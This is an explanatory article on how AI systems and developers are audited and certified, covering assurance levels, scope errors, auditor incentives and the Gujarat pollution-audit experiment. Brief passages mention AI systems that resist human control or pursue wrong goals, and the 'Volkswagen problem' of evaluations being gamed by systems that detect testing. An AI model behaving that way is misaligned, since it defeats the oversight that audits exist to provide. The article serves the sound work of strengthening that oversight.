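# Auditing and certifying AI systems: how it is done and what makes it work

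## What audits and certificates of AI systems are

An audit of an AI system is a systematic, independent check of the system, or of the company behind it, against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion. A certificate is a formal statement by an outside body that a product, process or organisation meets a named standard. Such outside checks are routine in finance, aviation and food production, but recent and patchy in AI. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, and American lawmakers and AI companies have since proposed competing plans for checking far more capable systems.

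### The main terms

Suppose a software vendor sells employers a tool that ranks job applications. The vendor says that an applicant's sex does not affect the ranking. A researcher feeds the tool 10,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and counts how often the rank changes. This is an evaluation, which is a test or measurement of what a model or system does. The researcher cannot use the count to judge whether the tool is acceptable until someone has decided how many changes are too many.

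An audit starts from that decision. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), a vocabulary published by two international standards bodies, defines an audit as a process of gathering information about an object and judging objectively how far it fulfils specified requirements. The requirements come first, because otherwise the auditor would not know what information to gather. An auditor of the ranking tool might require that sex alone change the rank in at most one pair in a hundred. They could then repeat the researcher's test, confirm that employers use the same version of the tool, compare the result with the vendor's own records, and report whether the tool meets the criterion. The evaluation supplies evidence for the audit but does not replace it. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American civil-liberties organisation, likewise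 recommends that evaluators set the threshold for concern before they run a test and disclose which version of the system they examined.

Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows whether a product or organisation meets its requirements, including testing, auditing and certification. ISO/IEC call it a declaration when a vendor states that its own ranking tool conforms, and a certification when an independent body states this. The certificate may cover the tool itself or the way the vendor manages its AI work, as with ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems. Accreditation is an authority's formal recognition that a certifier is competent and impartial. It does not show whether the ranking tool is any good. A certificate does not by itself carry a legal guarantee, and the body that issued it can suspend or withdraw it.

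The same vocabulary classifies reviews by who carries them out. In a first-party review, the vendor checks its own tool. This includes reviews by a consultant from another firm who works on the vendor's behalf and under its control. A second-party review comes from someone with a user's interest in the tool, such as an employer deciding whether to buy it. The standard also puts consumer groups and consumer-protection regulators in this category. A third-party reviewer is independent of the vendor and has no user's interest in the tool.

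In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed outside assessments of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. They found that when an assessment uses non-public information, the developer can substantially influence when it happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

Assurance is justified confidence in a claim, and also the work that provides it. Accountants distinguish two levels, reasonable and limited. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance work outside historical financial accounts, defines both. To give reasonable assurance, a practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then states an opinion. A practitioner who gives limited assurance does less work, accepts a greater risk, and gives a weaker conclusion, stating only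 whether anything came to their attention that suggests a material misstatement.

For the ranking tool, a limited assurance engagement might consist of reading the vendor's test report and interviewing two engineers. A reasonable assurance engagement might rerun the tests on the live version and trace a sample of real rankings through the logs. Readers can easily mistake a limited assurance conclusion for a reasonable assurance one, because "nothing came to our attention" sounds as if the auditor looked thoroughly and found no problems, when it may only mean that the auditor checked little. For frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale of four AI Assurance Levels, the highest of which is meant to rule out deliberate deception by the company.

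### Model, system and company

An AI audit can usually examine at least three things: the model, the system built on it, and the company behind each. The model is the trained network, which the vendor of the ranking tool may well have licensed from another developer. The vendor builds the system by adding instructions for the model, filters, data sources and the screen that recruiters see. Each company decides when to release a new version, who may override a warning and how to guard the data.

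A sound finding about a model can mislead about the system built around it. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging the whole by one part. A new instruction or an extra data source can change how a system behaves even when the underlying model stays the same. Judging a system by its model alone can also overstate its risk, since strong controls may contain a model's worrying tendencies. Companies also run many versions at once, and the one an auditor sees may be the best behaved.

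If the vendor of the ranking tool adds an instruction to favour applicants from certain firms, last year's audit of the language model does not cover the effect. An audit of the tool does not show whether the vendor retests it after each update, which is a matter of company practice. Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors of frontier developers should treat the whole company as the most important level of analysis. For a narrow hiring tool, it may be enough to check the system as employers actually use it, provided the auditor does not claim to have checked more.

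### Why publication is not enough

The vendor knows what data went into the ranking tool, which tests it failed and what has changed since. The employer who buys it knows much less, and the applicant may not know that a tool did the ranking. This gap harms the market as well as people. Brundage and colleagues point to adverse selection, in which careful developers pay for safety work while less careful ones spend less and make the same claims. Because buyers cannot tell them apart, competition rewards safety claims rather than safety work.

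Making developers publish what they know helps, partly because it gives auditors definite claims to check, but it cannot close the gap. Developers have good reasons to keep some of the material private. The applications that would show how the tool treats real people contain those people's personal data. Details of a safeguard can help someone defeat it, and frontier developers already withhold parts of their analysis of chemical and biological weapons risks for that reason. Much of the rest takes expertise to interpret. Readers of a company's own report also cannot tell whether the company softened or left out an unwelcome result.

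An auditor can act as a go-between for a company and the public. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) describes auditors in other industries who get access to restricted information, then either vouch for the company's claims or release the information in anonymised or aggregated form. An auditor of the ranking tool could examine thousands of real applications under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the share of each group that the tool placed near the top, so the public could compare the groups without seeing anyone's application.

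This reasoning faces two serious objections. The first is that auditing moves the problem of trust without removing it, since outsiders who could not check the vendor cannot easily check the auditor either. Brundage and colleagues cite the financial auditing failures at Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. The second is that a scheme can be badly built. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) warns that such a scheme could miss the most consequential risks, or protect AI companies more than the people their systems affect.

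The other objection is that checking a claim is only as useful as the claim itself. A company that promises only to have "thought about safety" before release will pass any audit of that promise. Brundage and colleagues accept this point, so they want auditors to apply outside standards as well as the company's own statements. Neither objection justifies relying on publication alone, but together they mean that an audit's value depends heavily on the auditor's independence and the choice of criteria.

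### Origins

The word "audit" came to the study of algorithms from social science more than from accounting. In the 1970s economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the "audit study" to detect racial discrimination in housing. Researchers later sent employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha and compared the replies. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed using this method on online platforms such as Google and YouTube. Its opening case was SABRE, an airline booking system whose owner, American Airlines, had arranged the search results to favour its own flights. The company's president told the US Congress that this was the point of building the system. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney searched Google for people's names and looked at the ads beside the results. Ads hinting that the person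 had been arrested were 25% more likely to appear when the name sounded Black than when it sounded white, according to course slides from Penn HCI. Outsiders can do such audits without the company's help. By 2021 there were enough of them for a systematic literature review, *Problematic Machine Behavior*.

A second line of work, on how outsiders could check what developers said about themselves, began in about 2020. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) observed that AI companies had widely adopted ethics principles, but that the principles were not binding and outsiders could seldom tell whether a company followed them. The paper called for "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence can support or count against, though it conceded that some important claims cannot be verified. Its first recommendation was a task force to study how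 to conduct and fund third-party audits. The 2026 proposal for frontier AI auditing belongs to this line of work and, unlike the platform audits of the 2010s, depends on deep, secure access to non-public information. By September 2026, the plans that CDT surveyed included independent verification organizations that would certify models, a single testing body, government approval before release, and outside assessors embedded within AI companies.

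### How researchers use the word "audit"

The word "audit" now covers very different activities. Bogen observes that people often use auditing, impact assessment, red-teaming (adversarial testing to provoke failures), evaluation and assurance interchangeably. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon), a scoping review published in August 2026, quantified part of the problem. The team looked for audits of system integration, which is how an AI system's parts work together, with their surroundings and with other systems. They searched six databases in November 2024 and added 77 documents from their own collection, for a total of 4,259. Three reviewers screened titles and abstracts, two votes decided whether a document went on to full reading, and 58 documents remained. The team coded these by theme, recording who took part in each audit, what it assessed and what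 it produced.

Of the 58 documents, 65.5% proposed an audit approach rather than applying an existing one. Only 44.8% used the word "auditor", and those seldom described the auditor's position or qualifications. Developers of the audited system took part in 46.6% of the audits, and nearly three quarters took an internal approach. Fewer than 5% of the documents cited an established standard or certification. Together, the documents covered more than 28 approaches to assessing 33 different qualities.

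Davis and colleagues compared these audits with integration audits in aerospace, which require an independent external auditor, a traceable process that follows a standard, and tests of the whole system for system-level faults. The reviewers had selected documents that met the third condition, but as a group the documents did not meet the first two. The reviewers concluded that these audits resemble evaluations more than formal audits.

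The figures cover only part of the literature, because the search focused on academic databases and English-language documents, ended before the proposals of 2025 and 2026, and probably missed work by industry and community groups. They do not give a failure rate for commercial audits. Some of the gaps arise because a large share of the documents propose audits that have not been carried out, so nobody has had to appoint an auditor. But the reviewers accepted whatever each document called an audit, so the sample is fair evidence of how loosely researchers use the word.

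The label "audit" therefore gives little information to anyone relying on one. An employer who hears that the ranking tool "passed an audit" still has to find out who did the work and under whose control, which version they examined, what criteria they applied and how much assurance they meant to give. If the vendor cannot name the criteria or the auditor, the employer has at best an evaluation.

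### The steps of an audit

ISO/IEC divide conformity assessment into selection, determination, review, decision, attestation and surveillance. Applied to an AI system, the work usually runs in this order:

1. Set the question: the object, the criteria and the assurance level.
2. Appoint a competent auditor who is independent of the auditee, the company or agency under audit.
3. Arrange access to the system, the records and the staff.
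4. Test the system and gather other evidence.
5. Review the evidence, reach a conclusion and report it.
6. Issue a certificate, if the scheme provides for one, and check again as the system changes.

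## Deciding what an audit must establish

Before an auditor tests anything, someone has to decide what the audit will examine, which criteria the auditor will apply, and how certain the conclusion must be. Two auditors can examine the same company without error and still reach opposite conclusions because their audits differed on these points.

Companies can commit to an audit before deciding what it must establish. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that calls for outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the companies' own safety controls work. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, but have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for the controls in place. An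 auditor could therefore be under contract for a month before there are any agreed standards to audit against. Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that a developer and an evaluator can agree on a narrow scope, and that customers may then mistake a favourable report for a broad endorsement. Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of assurance and stands to gain from stricter rules, but the risk is real wherever readers do not see the scope.

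### Model, system or company

Auditing a model on its own is useful because many products rest on the same few models, so one sound check helps every business that builds on them. Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of such a business is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model or system. An audit of the deployed system comes closer to what people use, and it suits a buyer deciding about one product. Auditing the whole company takes far more work, but it can catch risks that never show up in a product.

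Brundage and colleagues base their case for auditing the company on four errors of scope, all of them forms of abstraction error. They call one of these "portfolio blindness". Suppose a company's chatbot answers medical questions, and an auditor tests the public version and finds it well controlled. The company also supplies a hospital group with a less restricted version, and its engineers use an internal version with wider permissions. The finding about the public chatbot is true, but it is a poor guide to the company's overall risk.

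"Configuration drift" happens when the settings around a model change. For example, a month after an audit, a company might keep the same model but loosen the filter that blocks advice on drug doses. The audit results would then no longer describe the product people use. The same mismatch can exist from the first day if the auditor tested a trial copy with different settings from the live product.

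Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe together. Suppose one component of the chatbot summarizes a patient's history. It scores well for accuracy and brevity but sometimes omits old details, such as a childhood reaction to penicillin. Another component suggests treatments and reliably avoids any drug flagged as unsafe in that summary. If the summary omits the reaction, the chatbot may recommend penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it, even though each component passed its own test.

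The last error concerns security. A company may guard its public interface carefully but leave its training infrastructure or stored model weights exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters that the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have had intellectual property from their AI research stolen.

To avoid these errors, the paper proposes that lead auditors combine evidence about models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. Computing power that a company cannot account for may point to an undisclosed training run. Evidence about governance, such as who wrote a document and under what incentives, helps an auditor judge how far to trust the other evidence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calls this the most expansive audit scope in the literature, but notes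 that nobody had proposed auditing whether a company's staff understand their own systems.

The four errors are a strong argument against drawing conclusions about a company from one product, but they do not show that every audit must cover a whole company. Brundage and colleagues accept audits of single components if the auditor relates the conclusion to the wider context. They also concede that auditors still lack a standard way to combine so many kinds of evidence into one judgement about a company's risk.

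### Which risks to include

The object of an audit also needs a list of risks, since nobody can check a company for everything. Brundage and colleagues propose four categories:

- Intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, fraud or work on biological weapons.
- Unintended system behaviour, such as an AI agent that permanently deletes critical files. The category includes systems that pursue the wrong goal or resist human control.
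- Information security, which covers the theft of models or user data and sabotage of the systems.
- Emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or the facilitation of self-harm.

They compared the list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and failures. The list covered every incident that involved a frontier system and did very significant harm, a standard that excluded accidents with self-driving cars, for example. This is a fairly lenient test, because the list could pass it and still miss kinds of harm that have not yet occurred. The list also deliberately leaves out slow, society-wide effects, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

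An auditor who checked only what the law requires would cover fewer categories of risk in some places than in others. Brundage and colleagues judge that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers social phenomena. They judge that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both laws on frontier AI, fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and do not cover social phenomena. A developer could therefore pass a compliance audit in California even if its chatbot fostered dependence in vulnerable users.

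The time frame also matters. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes between asking whether a developer handles its current risks adequately and asking whether it is on track to handle later ones. Current risks are easier to assess, but Buck thinks they will probably stay minor until shortly before they become severe. Assessing preparedness could give earlier warning, but it relies on contentious assumptions about how AI will develop.

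### Law, outside standard or the company's own policy

A legal criterion applies to every company the law covers, and a company that fails it may face penalties. For frontier developers, however, the law gives auditors little to measure. Brundage and colleagues found few substantive standards in existing regulation, which generally requires companies to have safety and security policies but does not always specify what the policies must achieve. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes how SB 53 leaves companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while giving government bodies powers to verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois followed with similar frameworks, and the Illinois law adds a compliance audit. Under laws of this type, an audit of legal compliance can largely become an audit against the company's own policy.

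An outside standard would make companies comparable and prevent them from choosing their own tests. According to Brundage and colleagues, no generally accepted standard for frontier AI is detailed enough yet. Writing one is difficult because companies tend to optimise for whatever the standard measures, and because standards bodies take years to revise a text while AI capabilities change within months. The paper therefore recommends keeping goals stable and changing testing practices often. It also mentions proposals for governments to set a maximum level of risk and leave private bodies to work out how companies can stay below it.

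The last possible criterion is the company's own policy, which is usually the easiest to find and the easiest to manipulate. Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, while another promises to "take account of" that risk. The first releases a model after a borderline test result and the auditor reports a breach, while the second releases a more dangerous model after a short meeting about the risk and passes. If customers treat the two reports as comparable, both developers learn to promise less. A company could also weaken its policy just before the audit.

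An audit that checks only whether a company follows its own safety framework can still be useful. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) addresses the problem that outsiders often cannot tell whether frontier developers follow the frameworks they publish. A review can settle this, though the paper treats whether the framework is adequate as a separate question. A company's policy may contain promises far more specific than the law's requirements, and a broken promise is hard to dismiss as a difference of opinion about safety. If the review finds that the company kept its promises, critics can debate the policy itself instead of guessing about the company's conduct.

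To make manipulation harder, the auditor can settle on a dated version of the policy at the start, report any later changes, and state separately whether the policy meets outside criteria. The auditor should also set the criteria for success before seeing any results, but Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the audit's scope if they find something unexpected.

### How much confidence: the AI Assurance Levels

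The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues describe how confident an auditor is in a conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Brundage and colleagues give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty", and the last column shows their view of feasibility in January 2026.

| Level | Access | Effort and cost | Feasibility |
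|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests from outside on several versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Feasible, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the inside of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use, safety and decisions; interviews across departments | Several months; about $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, given investment in secrecy safeguards and standard methods |
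| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, training data, relevant staff and decisions; continuous monitoring | Several years; several million dollars a year | Very difficult; possibly early 2027 with prompt investment |
| AAL-4, very high | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Continuous, with several independent teams; several million dollars a year | Infeasible; possibly late 2027 with prompt investment |

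At AAL-1, auditors largely accept the company's statements without verifying them. They can detect dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, basic failures of safeguards, and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documents. They cannot rule out abilities that only skilled testers would uncover, staff practices that differ from the documents, or systems the company didn't mention. A typical conclusion would be that, in three weeks of testing, auditors found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks.

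AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, compare release decisions with the written policy, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers get. This can expose negligence, selective reporting of good results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas they examine. The auditors still assume that those areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them, so they could miss a hidden training run or a sophisticated fraud.

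At AAL-3, auditors may examine anything, and they use records of computing power to check for large undisclosed training runs. They can detect most concealment, but they cannot rule out tampering with the monitoring tools, collusion between several parties, or compromised hardware. Brundage and colleagues accept that someone who expects the company to exploit every chance to cheat would still not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high.

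AAL-4 is for that sceptic. It draws on the verification of arms-control treaties, and the paper suggests that it could one day support an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. Several teams with no shared dependencies would inspect sites without warning, take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Even then, a new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography could defeat them. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem", the difficulty of making safety evaluations proof against deception. The name refers to the carmaker whose engine software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them.

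Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their timetable is a forecast that depends on investment. Several co-authors work at organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that already assess frontier models, so they have an interest in the field's growth.

Buck objects that the framework, like much of the literature, combines producing facts, for instance by attacking a system to test its defences, with analysing evidence that others have produced. The two jobs require different skills, and Buck sees no strong reason for one organisation to do both. The framework partly meets this objection by letting a lead auditor hire specialists, but its labels do not make the distinction clear. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among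 the first AAL-1 audits, while Buck classes the same review as analysis of evidence only. Readers therefore cannot assume from an AAL-1 label that the auditor ran any tests, so the audit report has to state whether they did.

### A framework for ordinary systems

A housing agency with a single scoring tool has little need for the level of verification a treaty would require. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) offer a framework better suited to such cases in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They call it "assurance" and reserve "audit" for a check of outcomes, usually after deployment. Their method is still an audit by the ISO/IEC definition, because an outsider checks a system against stated criteria.

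The framework has four tools. A responsibility matrix shows what leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected communities should each do at every stage, from the first idea to monitoring after launch. An interview protocol lists the questions for each group. A maturity matrix grades both the process and its outcomes at each stage as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. For example, a team gets the lowest process grade for how well a system fits an organisation's work if it has not considered how people do the task today. The last tool is a report template with four overall ratings: inadequate access, failure to meet baseline expectations, baseline compliance without evidence of best practice, and compliance with best practice.

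Two of the researchers tried the framework on two tools. One tagged business documents at a large private firm, which had already retired it. The other was for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, which was still testing it. They interviewed four people at the firm and seven at the agency. At the firm, managers had pushed the project forward to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was technically feasible. The team had not adequately consulted the people who would use the tool, and its designer described "building something that no one was asking for". At the agency, a user wanted to know how the tool affected people but had no way to find out. Both projects had also lost knowledge when staff left. Kim and colleagues conclude that an outside review may be most valuable at the start, when a bad idea is still easy to abandon.

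The researchers also interviewed six experts in auditing and governance, most of whom found the framework sound and easy to learn. But one thought it was too general, and another thought it applied less well to general-purpose AI. A third could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to third-party assurance.

The trials are good evidence that structured interviews can reveal management failures, but weak evidence for the rest of the framework. The researchers collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system, so they tested the process half of the maturity matrix much more than the outcome half. On their own scale, a real audit with so little material would presumably be rated "inadequate access". They also built the matrix partly from interviews about the document tool, then applied it to the same tool. They describe their evidence as exploratory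 and call for long-term studies comparing teams with and without the framework.

### From a slogan to a claim

An auditor cannot check the statement "our assistant is safe for medical questions", because it does not specify which assistant, which questions or how safe. The company and the auditor can make the statement checkable in stages. The figures in this example are invented.

They first define the object of the audit as version 4.2 of the assistant, with the instructions, filters and medical search index that the company used on 1 March 2027. They limit the setting to adults in Britain who describe their own symptoms in English through the public app. Next they replace "safe" with a particular failure, one of the worst in medical advice, in which the assistant does not tell someone with an emergency to seek emergency care. Three emergency doctors read each test case and decide by majority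 whether it is an emergency.

The audit must show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.5%. Suppose the auditor runs 1,000 emergency cases that fairly represent what users ask. If the true miss rate were 0.5%, the auditor would see at most one miss about 4% of the time, and at most two misses about 12% of the time. The result therefore supports the claim only if there is at most one miss, even though two misses would be an observed rate of only 0.2%. An assistant that sent everybody to hospital would pass this test, so the claim also needs a limit on false alarms.

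Finally, the claim needs an expiry condition. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each certification specify the conditions on which it rests and the changes that call for a new review, although they note that experts have not agreed how large a change should count. If every small update ended the claim, a company that updates weekly would hardly ever have a valid one. The auditor might instead rerun the test cases after minor updates and require a new audit after major ones. The finished claim could read:

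> Version 4.2 of the assistant, in its configuration of 1 March 2027, misses fewer than 0.5% of emergencies that adults in Britain describe in English through the public app (95% confidence). It wrongly advises emergency care in fewer than 10% of other cases. This claim expires on 1 September 2027, or earlier if the company replaces the model, the assistant fails a rerun of the tests after an update to its instructions, filters or search index, or the company confirms that a missed emergency led to serious harm.

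An auditor could test this claim from outside at AAL-1, but would have to take the company's word that the public app runs the same version and configuration. Confirming that would require AAL-2 access. The claim does not cover children's symptoms, drug doses, other languages or the privacy of the conversations, so the company would need further claims, each with its own tests, before it could advertise the assistant as safe for medical questions in general.

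## Choosing, paying and supervising the auditor

Suppose the auditor of the medical assistant finds two missed emergencies in 1,000 cases, one more than the claim allows. In most audit markets, the company under audit picks and pays the auditor, then decides whether to rehire it the next year. The auditor therefore has a financial reason to treat one of the misses as a borderline case.

### What strictness costs an auditor

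The strength of this temptation depends on how much the auditor stands to lose by reporting a fault and by letting it pass. Suppose an adverse opinion carries a 50% chance of losing a client worth $6 million in future fees. Reporting the fault then costs the auditor $3 million on average. Suppose also that if the auditor lets the fault pass, there is a 5% chance that someone later traces it to the audit, and the auditor then pays a penalty in fines, damages and lost business. Reporting the fault is the better financial choice only if that penalty is above $60 million, since 5% of $60 million is $3 million.

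Many audit firms could not pay that much. For a firm that would go bankrupt at $20 million, a $60 million penalty is no worse than a $20 million one, so its expected loss from leniency is at most $1 million. It may be easier to change the other numbers. If re-checks raise the chance of discovery from 5% to 20%, the necessary penalty falls to $15 million. If instead the company can no longer dismiss its auditor, and the chance of losing the fees falls to 5%, the necessary penalty is $6 million. With both changes, it is $1.5 million.

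The calculation treats auditors as purely self-interested, which is unfair to many of them. But honest auditors can be biased too, and penalties do little about a bias that the auditor does not notice. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite earlier research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

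### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues ran a field experiment on these incentives among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. Audit teams needed specified science and engineering degrees and a new certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports.

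Before the experiment began in 2009, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the existing audit system produced unreliable information. Under it, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

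The researchers and the regulator tested a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed about half of the plants under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
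- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of these plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reports with actual pollution under both systems.

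Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particles in boiler smoke, they reported 7% of plants as over the limit, while the re-checks found 59% over it. The auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where a reading complies without looking suspiciously low, while the re-checks found 19% of plants there.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of plants in the band just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution under the new rules. The reform therefore changed how auditors behaved and did not merely attract better ones.

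About six months after the last audits, a separate survey also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. The drop came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think the regulator's penalties explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than 50%. More accurate audits seem to have changed how plants behaved only where they expected the regulator to act on the results.

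The evidence on reporting is stronger than the evidence on emissions. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average drop in emissions. The drop shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings, although they give good reasons to believe those readings are genuine. The study lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that re-checkers might eventually start to collude with auditors.

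The experiment also cannot show which of the new rules were responsible for the results, because the researchers tested them as a package. They argue that the rules depend on one another. If plants paid into a pool but still chose their auditors, they would look for lenient ones. If auditors earned more without any re-checks, they could keep the extra money or pass it back to the plant. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this rule had its own effect, but that comparison was not randomised.

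Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015. Software assigns the auditors, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can choose who audits which plant, and plants pay a fixed fee, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong. National rules issued in 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to LiveLaw's *Green Audits*. Their provisions on payment are weaker. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that the rules forbid financial ties between auditors and the industries they audit, but do not mention the conflict of interest created by how auditors are paid, and leave fees to government guidelines.

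### From factories to AI developers

Audits of hiring tools and other ordinary decision systems could copy much of the Gujarat scheme because there are many vendors, the tests are fairly standard, and a second team can repeat them cheaply. Audits of frontier developers differ in important ways, so less of the scheme may apply to them.

Gujarat had 34 to 42 audit firms during the experiment, and more of them wanted to take part than the researchers could use. By contrast, only six companies signed the White House accord on outside auditors, and few organisations can assess their models. A lottery among three qualified auditors adds little, and it may send a specialist in biological weapons to a company whose main risk is cyberattacks. The lottery in Gujarat mattered less than the rule that a plant could not dismiss its auditor to get a better report or a lower price. A regulator could give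 AI auditors the same protection by choosing one it considers suitable, appointing it for a fixed term and giving the developer no say in renewal. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms longer than one year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and an auditor of a frontier developer has at least as much to learn.

Re-checks are harder to copy in AI auditing. The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places with the same methods. A second team could likewise rerun the medical assistant's 1,000 test cases, but it could not so easily repeat a judgement about whether a company's managers take warnings seriously. With six audits a year, a 20% sample would be about one audit, so it would make more sense to re-check a fifth of the tests in every audit. Independent re-checkers may also be hard to find. The colleges could never audit the plants in the study themselves,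 so they had no future fees to protect, but a competent re-checker in frontier AI is likely to be competing with the auditor for the same contracts.

One substitute, secretly testing the auditor, may suit AI better than factories. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could arrange for an auditor to receive a copy of a model with a known fault, such as a filter that fails in one language, and check whether the auditor reports it. This would test the auditor's skill and honesty together, but it would need the developer's help and would show little about whether the auditor would report other kinds of faults.

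Besides fees, frontier developers can offer auditors early access to unreleased models, which evaluators need for their research, and jobs, since developers and auditors hire from the same small group of experts. A central pool would not remove those incentives.

### Other ways to choose and pay

Fee pools now have some support in the AI industry. In a policy framework published in June 2026, Anthropic asks governments to fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding, so that evaluators do not depend financially on any one developer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a draft state law on AI auditors, quotes the framework. A pool can still leave auditors dependent on the industry as a whole. If developers control the fund, they can keep fees too low for thorough work, much as price competition did in Gujarat. A levy that a public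 body sets and collects would avoid this.

A regulator that assigns auditors also needs to fix their fee, because an auditor who was sure of the job and could negotiate the price might charge a company whatever it would pay to avoid a bad report. The fee also has to cover the cost of the work. In Gujarat, auditors who began to take real measurements spent about 26,000 rupees more per audit but received only 21,000 more, so the higher fee mostly covered the extra work rather than rewarding honesty.

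Someone who relies on the audit could pay for it instead, such as an insurer that must cover the harm if a system fails. An insurer can lose money when an auditor misses a fault, so it has a reason to want a strict auditor. Credit ratings offer some indirect evidence. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed most where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. But an insurer has no reason to pay an auditor to look for harms its policy excludes, which may include catastrophes or harm to the public. It may also want to keep the findings private.

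Public funding frees auditors from relying on the organisations they audit for income, but exposes them to budget cuts and political pressure. Even enrolling AI auditors, without paying for any audits, would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the responsible agency's estimate in *AB 1405* (2025), the Senate Committee on Appropriations' fiscal analysis of a California bill to set up such a scheme. Brundage and colleagues' estimates imply that the same money would pay for at most ten audits of a frontier developer at their moderate assurance level.

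Cooling-off periods make people wait before moving from an auditee to its auditor, or the other way round, so that they don't assess their own recent work or go easy on a future employer. In a field as small as frontier AI, a long cooling-off period could exclude many of the people who understand the systems best. Rotation limits how long one firm can keep a client. Gujarat's three-year limit shows that rotation does little on its own, because an auditor known for leniency moves on to another plant that wants a lenient auditor.

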